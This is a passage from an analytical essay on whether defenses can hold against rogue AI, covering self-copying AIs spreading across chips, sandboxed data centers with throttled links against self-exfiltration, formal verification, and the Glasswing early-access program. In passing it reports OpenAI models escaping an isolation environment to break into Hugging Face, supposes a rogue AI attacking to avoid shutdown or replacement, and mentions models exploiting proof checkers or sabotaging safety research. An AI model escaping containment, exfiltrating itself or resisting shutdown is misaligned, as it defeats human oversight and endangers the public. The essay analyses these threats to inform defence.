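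In Shapira's August 2025 interview *The Man Who Might Solve AI Alignment*, Byrnes put himself "very strongly on the offense side" because destroying things is easier than creating them. He also expects future AIs to run one copy on each chip, so an AI that hacks a second chip doubles its strength and can then double it again.

Hardening could greatly slow that growth. Suppose every copy takes over one more chip per day. A single copy becomes about a million in 20 days, and defenders must remove more than half of the copies daily to shrink their number. If hardening makes nine out of ten attempts fail, the number of copies grows by 10 percent a day, takes about 145 days to reach a million, and shrinks if defenders remove a tenth of them daily. This assumes that the attempts fail independently. If one undiscovered flaw opens all the hardened chips, the protection disappears at once. Even when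 hardening works, defenders still have to find and remove copies.

Byrnes also sees a version of the constraint gap, and adds that out-of-control AGIs don't need to coordinate people with different beliefs and goals. Max Ra replied that the human environment would be very hostile to AIs that people had not verified as good, or had caught lying or stealing. That seems right for an AI on the run, but such distrust helps much less in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the government believes that the hostile AI is on its side.

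### Facts about AI and views about defense

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the facts. Kokotajlo would accept much of Buterin's case if progress were slow, there were several rivals, and at least one trustworthy AI were near the frontier. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts its scenarios by two of the same questions: how fast AI advances and whether one actor dominates its development. Byrnes expects a single AI able to take over the world, so he thinks the outcome depends on its motives.

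Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on those facts. Kokotajlo prefers hardening potential targets where possible, but points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the priority must be to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy, though people might tolerate misalignment in weaker ones. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he judged misuse of AI by weak actors to be mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where offense may beat defense.

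Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* takes the opposite view of defense in general. It argues that if offense usually won, countries would attack each other constantly, yet most times and places have been peaceful. This is weak evidence for hardening because one of the post's main examples is nuclear weapons, which have kept the peace through the threat of retaliation and do nothing to stop an incoming missile.

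| Situation | Who can design defenses? | Likely value of advance defense |
|---|---|---|
| An early rogue AI no stronger than its opponents | People and existing AIs | High, since modest barriers may stop it |
| Slow progress and several rivals, some with trustworthy AIs | People and trustworthy AIs | High, since defenses can keep improving |
| One dominant AI that leaders wrongly trust | Mostly the hostile AI | Limited to what people built and checked earlier |
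| Several hostile AIs that cooperate | Mostly the hostile AIs | Limited, unless one defects |

Otto and SammyDMartin give reasons why a rogue AI might attack before it is strong enough to be confident of winning. It might expect its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, in which case a small chance of success is better than none. It might also overestimate its abilities or want something short of world domination. Hardening can be useful against such an AI even if it could not withstand a superintelligence, so this case deserves more attention than it got in the LessWrong thread.

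### Kokotajlo's 2026 alternative

Kokotajlo's own proposal would make the favorable situations more likely. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a late-July interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), the plan calls for open research and for letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. This would weaken the concentration of power on which his reply to Buterin depended. His median estimate is still that AI will completely take over AI research by the end of 2028. AI Futures Project gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption.

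Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that depends more on treaties and inspections than on hardening the world, but it does harden the data centers where AIs run. These would be guarded, with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to send out a copy of itself. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything it did and report suspicious behavior to people. The AIs inside, about as capable as the best human experts, would spend roughly a decade working out how to make their successors trustworthy. The developers would face Demski's problem again, because they would be relying on research by AIs that might want it to fail.

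Restricting the connection is hard because a one-terabyte model could be sent out over 20 years at only about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than a home modem of the late 1990s. A data center with many customers sends out far more text than that, so its operators would also have to make sure that the AI was not hiding pieces of itself in its answers. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of these controls would contain a true superintelligence, which is why the plan postpones building one.

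## Can software be made secure before an attack?

Buterin's optimism about software depends on developers finding a program's vulnerabilities before they release it. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to gain access or cause harm. Fixing flaws one at a time is slow, and nobody can be sure how many are left. Developers can also remove a whole class of flaw by building programs in a way that rules it out, or they can limit the damage that any flaw can do.

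### Memory-safe languages

The best-studied class of security flaw is mistakes in handling memory. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a user's name and somebody sends 150. In C, a language from the 1970s that most operating systems still rely on, nothing stops the program from writing the extra 50 bytes over whatever comes next in memory. If those bytes replace the address of the program's next instruction, the sender can choose what the computer does.

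A memory-safe language blocks the extra 50 bytes by checking each access and halting the program when one falls outside the right area. It also keeps a program from using memory it has already given back. Rust, the language Google has adopted for much of Android's new code, does this with rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data. Rust's compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, rejects any program that breaks the rules. The sender of the 150 bytes may still crash the program, but cannot take it over this way.

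*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 percent of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. The best-known measurements behind that figure come from Microsoft and Google products with a lot of C and C++ code, so the share is probably lower for software in general.

The clearest evidence that changing the programming language works comes from Android. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The yearly number of these flaws fell from 223 to 85 by 2022. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep put the share below 20 percent. He counted one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release, compared with roughly 1,000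 per million lines of C and C++ in its historical data. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, since attackers have had less time to study the newer code, but the gap is more than a thousandfold, so Rust would still be much safer after a large correction.

Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer per line than new code. So Google mainly had to switch languages for new code. However, these estimates are based on the flaws people had found, and a much better searcher may find flaws in old code that people missed.

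Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, a shop's website might let a customer see somebody else's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### Sandboxing and least privilege

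A sandbox is a restricted environment for a program that handles untrusted material. Google's Chrome browser runs the code that draws a web page in a separate process, and the operating system blocks that process from directly accessing the user's files. To upload a file, the page must go through a more privileged process, which checks the request. An attacker who takes over the page-drawing code therefore needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

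Sandboxing applies least privilege, the principle that every program and person should have only the access their job requires. If a payroll clerk's account cannot alter the company's backups, an intruder who steals the clerk's password cannot use it to delete them. The administrator has to set these limits before the attack, but they work even if no one notices the intruder.

The weak point of a sandbox is its boundary. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them. A sandbox is also a program, and it usually runs on an operating system with millions of lines of code, any of which may contain the second flaw an attacker needs to get out.

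### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is a statement of a property the program should have. A computer checks the proof. A small example comes from Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A user could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords.

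A correct program would receive a message and a number *n*, and do the following:

1. Measure the message's real length, *L*.
2. If *n* is greater than *L*, return nothing.
3. Otherwise, return the first *n* bytes of the message.

The specification might be that, for every message and every whole number *n* from zero up, each byte of the reply comes from the message. The proof has two cases. If *n* is greater than *L*, the program stops at step 2 and the reply is empty, so it contains no bytes from elsewhere. If *n* is at most *L*, step 3 copies positions 1 to *n*, which all lie inside the message. The proof fails for OpenSSL's code, which lacked the check in step 2, because nothing establishes that *n* is at most *L*.

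Testing could never cover this many cases, since there are about 10^240 different 100-byte messages. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states. A program that always returned nothing would also satisfy the specification, so a developer who wanted a working service would have to add that the reply has *n* bytes whenever *n* is at most *L*. Neither version of the specification covers response time or whether the user should have access to the server.

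### seL4 and the helicopter

The standard example of a verified program in real use is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and what other programs may do, and a microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, it has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand. The proof took about 20 person-years, and the whole project, including design and documentation, took about 25.

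The main proof about the seL4 kernel shows that its C code always behaves as an abstract description of the kernel requires. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further proofs that the machine code matches the C and that the kernel correctly enforces its access rules. In practice, a program running on seL4 cannot access another program's memory unless the system's designers have allowed it, which makes seL4 a good boundary for a sandbox.

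DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software could be secured before an attack in a program called HACMS. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by members of the seL4 group and their partners, describes how engineers refitted Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They first ran the existing software in a compartment on top of the seL4 kernel, then split off risky parts such as the camera software, and finally moved the critical parts out to run directly on the kernel. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that professional hackers then had access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to take over the rest. They failed, although hackers had easily broken into an unprotected drone early in the program.

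I find the staged approach more encouraging than the failed attack. The engineers did not have to verify all the code on board, because they verified a small kernel and used it to contain the rest. One team's failure over six weeks doesn't rule out that another attacker could succeed, especially a more capable AI.

Compilers provide better statistical evidence. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, among the first big successes of verification. seL4's website cites a study that used randomly generated programs to find compilers that translated them wrongly. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the researchers could find no such errors, after about six years of computing time. Earlier in the study, they had found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts, as one would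 expect if the proof was preventing errors in the verified parts.

### The proofs of 2026

At seL4's rate of 375 lines per person-year, verifying the more than 30 million lines of Linux would take at least 80,000 person-years. AI has changed how much human labor verification takes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

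In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed libraries automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into statements that no possible input would cause a crash and proved them, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

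| The proofs cover | They leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Library functions that those tests never call |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| Compiled code for RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed memory budget | Compiled code for the x86 and ARM chips in most computers and phones |
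| Programs that do one thing at a time | Errors that arise when several threads run at once |

In some cases Claude had to patch bugs first, so those proofs apply only to the patched version. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is also imperfect, because showing that a program never crashes proves much less than showing that it always behaves correctly.

Two other projects fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering an entire Linux program on x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond crashes and describes AI agents that proved security properties of the messaging app Signal in machine code for ARM chips, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read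 earlier messages. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library.

### Do flaws run out?

Most software will have no such proofs for years, so it matters whether searching for flaws can find nearly all of them. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities at ten times the going price and publish them. He recognized that this makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse. Fixing 10 makes an attacker's job much harder if a program has 20, but makes almost no difference if it has 20,000.

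Rediscovery rates give a rough idea of the density of flaws. Suppose two teams search a program independently and find 100 flaws each. If 20 are the same, each team has found about a fifth of the total, so there are about 500. If only five are the same, there are about 2,000. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people find the same software flaw within a year, and their rates differ. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart) examined more than 200 secret flaws with working attack code. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7 percent of a typical stockpile, and the average flaw and its attack code lasted 6.9 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) used over 4,300 reported flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that at least two people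 find 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. The samples differ enough to explain much of the gap. RAND's flaws came from a private collection, which probably favored ones that others would miss, while *Taking Stock* covered popular products that many people were searching at once. At either rate, nobody else would discover most of an attacker's stockpile for at least a year.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives evidence that flaws do run out. Over seven and a half years, people reported fewer and fewer vulnerabilities in the code that had been in the OpenBSD operating system from the start. But a decline like this may only show that one generation of searchers has run out of ideas, and a newer one may find many more flaws. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with help from a new AI model, over ten times as many as an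 older model had found in version 148.

If both searchers keep improving, the advantage may change hands. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment by both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version of their argument takes a program with 1,000 flaws and two equally good, independent searchers. If each finds a share *p* of the flaws, the attacker knows of

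1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

that the defender has missed.

| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | About 48 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | About 10 | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | About 0.1 | About 10% |

The number of flaws that only the attacker has found grows until each side has found half of all the flaws, then shrinks. That number has to fall a long way before the defender is safe, and the example assumes that developers fix every flaw they find and add no new ones. The example also assumes that both sides search equally well, which would be false if a rogue AI had a better bug finder. But defenders who use the same model as the attacker may find nearly the same flaws, which would help them more than the table suggests.

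### Fifty remaining flaws

Suppose defenders find and fix 95 percent of the 1,000 flaws that an attacker could find. Fifty remain, and the attacker may need only one. If it has a 5 percent chance of finding each of them in the time available, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent by finding and fixing flaws alone, the defenders would have to fix 999 of the 1,000.

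Suppose they had used a memory-safe language and avoided 700 of the flaws. Finding 95 percent of the other 300 leaves 15, and the attacker's chance is 54 percent. That is a big improvement, but the attacker is still more likely than not to succeed.

Isolation does more because it makes the attacker find a second flaw. Suppose the program still has its 50 flaws but runs in a sandbox whose boundary is small enough to have only 20, and the defenders find 19 of those. The attacker has a 92 percent chance of finding one of the program's flaws and a 5 percent chance of finding the one left in the boundary. It needs both to get out, so its chance of escaping is a little under 5 percent. If the defenders prove that the boundary is secure, the chance is zero as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The attacker can still read or damage anything inside the sandbox, so what the designers put there matters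 as much as the boundary.

A 5 percent chance of a break-in is reassuring only if a defender has a single system to protect. An attacker who needs to break into only one of 50 such systems, each with different flaws, has about a 90 percent chance of success. This is a strong reason to put proofs at the boundaries that many organizations share.

### Ways around a proof

A proof that software meets its specification does not rule out errors in the specification itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification and modeling the system have become the bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. A partial answer to these concerns is that people have to check much less than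 the whole proof. The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines but rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in those lines could undermine the whole proof. People can test a specification by putting an old bug back into the program and seeing whether the proof now fails.

They also have to trust the checker. Ruthenis worries that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in one, and Keles notes that people discussing new proofs in Lean, another proof checker, already consider the possibility that a language model exploited a flaw in Lean itself. Checking the proof again with a separately written program makes such an exploit harder.

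A correct program can still fail because of its hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the processor works as its model predicts and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing channels, where an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Attackers have also exploited hardware directly, as in Rowhammer, where repeatedly reading the same memory cells flips bits in neighboring cells. Error-correcting memory catches many of these flips, and running sensitive programs on separate machines prevents most of these attacks because they need shared hardware. Both defenses cost money and provide less certainty than a proof.

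Bugs often turn up where verified code meets unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved. In the cryptographic library libcrux, a bug in an internal component caused verified code to produce wrong outputs. Symbolic Software (2026) criticized the developers for treating the component as separate, since users got corrupted results either way. A week later, the library's maker, Cryspen, said it was revising its documentation to be more precise about its guarantees (Bhargavan, 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). Better documentation helps buyers, but the helicopter's engineers did more by assuming that the unverified code would fail and containing it.

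Sometimes the failure lies outside the audited software. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, describes the theft of $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO in April 2026. According to the company, every audited component on the blockchain did exactly what its specification required, but the thieves had compromised the surrounding operational systems.

Proofs about software can't stop an intruder who has a stolen password, but defenders can remove a class of attack here too. A hardware security key is a small device that proves a user's identity only to the website where the user registered it, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had confirmed no account takeovers among its more than 85,000 employees since requiring such keys in early 2017. The keys don't help if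 an intruder controls a computer where the employee has already logged in.

Software is harder to protect when an attacker deceives the people who work on it. In 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan put a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after spending over two years earning its maintainer's trust. A proof that the tool never crashed would not have ruled out a back door that ran without crashing. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have made the back door harder to insert, and since approval happens before release, it takes no time during an attack. However, a patient AI might deceive both people or pose as one of them.

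The amount of old code is another obstacle. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite the program that runs most Python code in Lean, function by function, and prove properties of the rewritten code. By November 2026 they had covered 16 percent of the program and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Some banks and governments still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that has few verification tools.

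Defenders don't need to formally verify all software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, and only where there is a concrete plan to get the verified version adopted. Unverified software can run in sandboxes. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that cheap proofs could end the race to patch each new flaw. That might be true for new programs, but when verification reveals a bug in an existing program, the fix protects only the machines whose owners install it.

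## Does early access to frontier models give defenders enough time?

Users of unverified software depend on someone finding and fixing its flaws before an attacker exploits them. AI models have become very good at finding flaws, which helps whichever side has the better model. The developer of the best model can therefore give only defenders access at first, while they fix the flaws they find.

The strategy assumes that other developers will catch up. In 2025 Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, argued that the cost of matching a new AI ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so governments cannot prevent its spread for long. She called the time before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wanted society to use that time to prepare. The same year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, developed a version of this idea for computer security,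 called "differential access". Developers would offer low-risk tools widely, reserve riskier ones for vetted defenders, and withhold the most dangerous by default.

For any one flaw, the strategy works if

time to find + time to check and report + time to patch + time to install < head start.

Everything on the left happens before the attack, so nobody has to detect an intruder or approve a response in a hurry. But people still have to check each finding and approve each fix, so the oversight delay comes earlier and uses up part of the head start.

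### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic began the largest test of this idea on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the launch statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not plan to release it to the public. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and six other organizations got access, as did over 40 more that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

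One of the first finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Ozment and Schechter had seen reports of old flaws in OpenBSD decline by 2006, but that decline at least partly reflected the limits of what people could find at the time.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Some of the 200 can protect many others, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows disappears for every customer who installs the update. But Microsoft's early access doesn't help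 secure a hospital's own booking system or a program that a bank wrote for itself.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions a similar OpenAI program, Daybreak, which gives defenders early access to advanced models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive in June. Permissiveness matters to defenders because commercial models can refuse legitimate requests, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in. Anthropic addressed that problem in October by offering vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a 50-task evaluation in which Claude's safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for teams with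 the lowest level of access, and none for teams with the middle level. A company that wants this help during an attack has to apply for it beforehand.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

After six weeks, Anthropic published figures for the open-source projects it had scanned itself. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these counts for flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity:

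| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People assessed the finding | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| They confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Anthropic told the project's maintainers about a serious flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without an outside check because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

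The model was right nine times out of ten, and the delay came after it had found the bugs. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and poor-quality AI-written bug reports were already overwhelming them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and many of the 530 reports were recent, so part of the shortfall arose because maintainers had not yet had time to patch them.

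Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 came from the same model, and users of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These companies knew their code, had staff to work on it, and did not have to persuade a stranger that a bug was real.

The total had grown much larger by October. Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its open-source scanning through October. Over 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The 129,000 come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger, though that multiplier is a guess. More importantly, a verified flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily fixed, and Anthropic gave no matching count of how many the partners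 had fixed.

AI could also write more of the patches, and many Glasswing partners use it for that. But The Hacker News points to work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that a person must approve every patch in Claude Security. That is sensible, but it means that repair is still limited by how fast people can review patches.

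### VulnCheck's criticism

Seven months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck judged the project a staggering failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how people rate AI bug-hunting.

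The comparison of 217 with 37,966 is unfair to Anthropic. The ledger covers only open-source software, while nearly all the 129,000 flaws come from partners, many of them companies working on their own code. It therefore doesn't show how many flaws Apple or Microsoft has repaired. The 37,966 are also only candidate flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anybody checked it.

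The count of 217 fixed flaws is probably too low as well. On the same day, Anthropic's (2026) summary page listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers and 629 patched. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) breaks the ledger down into 4,866 flaws reported and 217 fixed, among other categories. Those two add up to 5,083, almost exactly the summary page's total for reported flaws. So about 400 of the patched flaws probably still appear in the ledger as merely reported, perhaps because Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends.

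Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws they knew about, which is better than 217 out of 37,966 but still poor. In May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported, or 6 percent, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals in November and doesn't hear about every patch.

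Garrity also doubts the rate of valid findings, which rose to 94.2 percent while the number of duplicates rose from two to well over a thousand. The rate does overstate how much useful work the model has done, because under Anthropic's definitions it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will never fix. But Garrity thinks the duplicates show that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue, whereas a duplicate in Anthropic's ledger is a match with another of Anthropic's own findings.

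His best evidence comes from curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. If other maintainers have the same experience, the reports Anthropic sends without human review will take up much of the time volunteers need for patching.

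Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the criticism when Poireault's article appeared. It had already conceded part of the criticism on October 8, when it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its remedy was a scanner whose results maintainers can request and check themselves, which moves the bottleneck to maintainers such as those at curl.

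Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. That low number is equally consistent with defenders finding and fixing the flaws first, which is the program's purpose, and with the flaws never having mattered much. It therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that the danger was overstated.

### How long the head start lasted

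The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards. Selected security partners got access during that time, which made the delay a small differential-access program. A maintainer takes about two weeks to patch one serious bug, so the delay leaves no time for anyone to install the patch.

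The end of that delay, about August 28, is 143 days after April 7. Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up depends on the test. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for building complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the models Glasswing was meant to stay ahead of "have now arrived". It also reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

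The research group Epoch AI combines several tests into an index of hacking ability. On this index, its *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so by this broader measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers slightly older models, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders. The US government's CAISI found a similar gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched a June open-weight model to a closed one from February. AISI cautioned that its estimate might not hold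 for a jump as big as Mythos Preview, but on the Chrome test, at least, matching that jump took under five months.

Some people doubt that the defenders' model, Mythos, was much better than others. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to settle the question. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. If they are right, attackers could find those bugs too, and the head start covered only the harder flaws and the ability to turn them into attacks.

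The 143 days can be compared with the time repairs take. In the example below, April 7 is day 0 and Mythos Preview finds each flaw on day 30. The example uses two weeks for a patch, which is Anthropic's average. It uses 90 days for installation, based on an October report in Infosecurity, the magazine Poireault writes for, which cited Moody's as saying that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. The other intervals are assumptions.

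| Flaw | Reported | Patch released | Patch installed | Result on day 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a browser, found by its maker, with automatic updates | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 58 | Safe, by 85 days |
| In an open-source library, patched in two weeks | Day 60 | Day 74 | Day 164 | Exposed, by 21 days |
| In the same library, patched in 90 days | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 240 | Exposed, by 97 days |

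The 90 days in the last row follow a convention that the finder of a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The convention dates from a time when few people could find the same flaw independently. If attackers get an equally good model on day 143, they may find a flaw that was supposed to stay secret until day 150.

A seven-month head start, the top of both Epoch AI's and AISI's ranges, would give defenders about 213 days. That would be enough to fix the flaw in the second row with 49 days to spare, but not the one in the third. Cutting installation from 90 days to 14 would help more, because the second flaw would then be fixed in time even with a four-month head start, and the third with a seven-month one. Defenders can control how fast they install updates but not how fast Z.ai trains its next model.

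These dates apply only to flaws that entered the process early. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Many of the rest may be false alarms or duplicates, but any real ones were as exploitable on the day GLM-5.3 came out as in April. In June, when the list was shorter, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through it.

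### The patch gap

Publishing a security fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it during the patch gap, the time between when the fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Few people used to have the skill to work out a flaw this way quickly.

At Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack six versions of Firefox, released between September 17 and October 26, using only the information that was public when each came out. The model produced a working attack on all six, each within the 48 hours allowed and for about $1,000. Preparing the experiment cost far more, and the total for Firefox exceeded $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same spending, though Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model might succeed. They reported their findings to Mozilla, which released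 a fix on October 27.

Both browsers now get weekly updates, which is fast for the software industry. If a developer publishes a fix the day after a weekly release, users cannot get it for another six days. If an attacker needs two days to build an attack, even the most careful user is exposed for four days, and others remain exposed until they restart their browsers.

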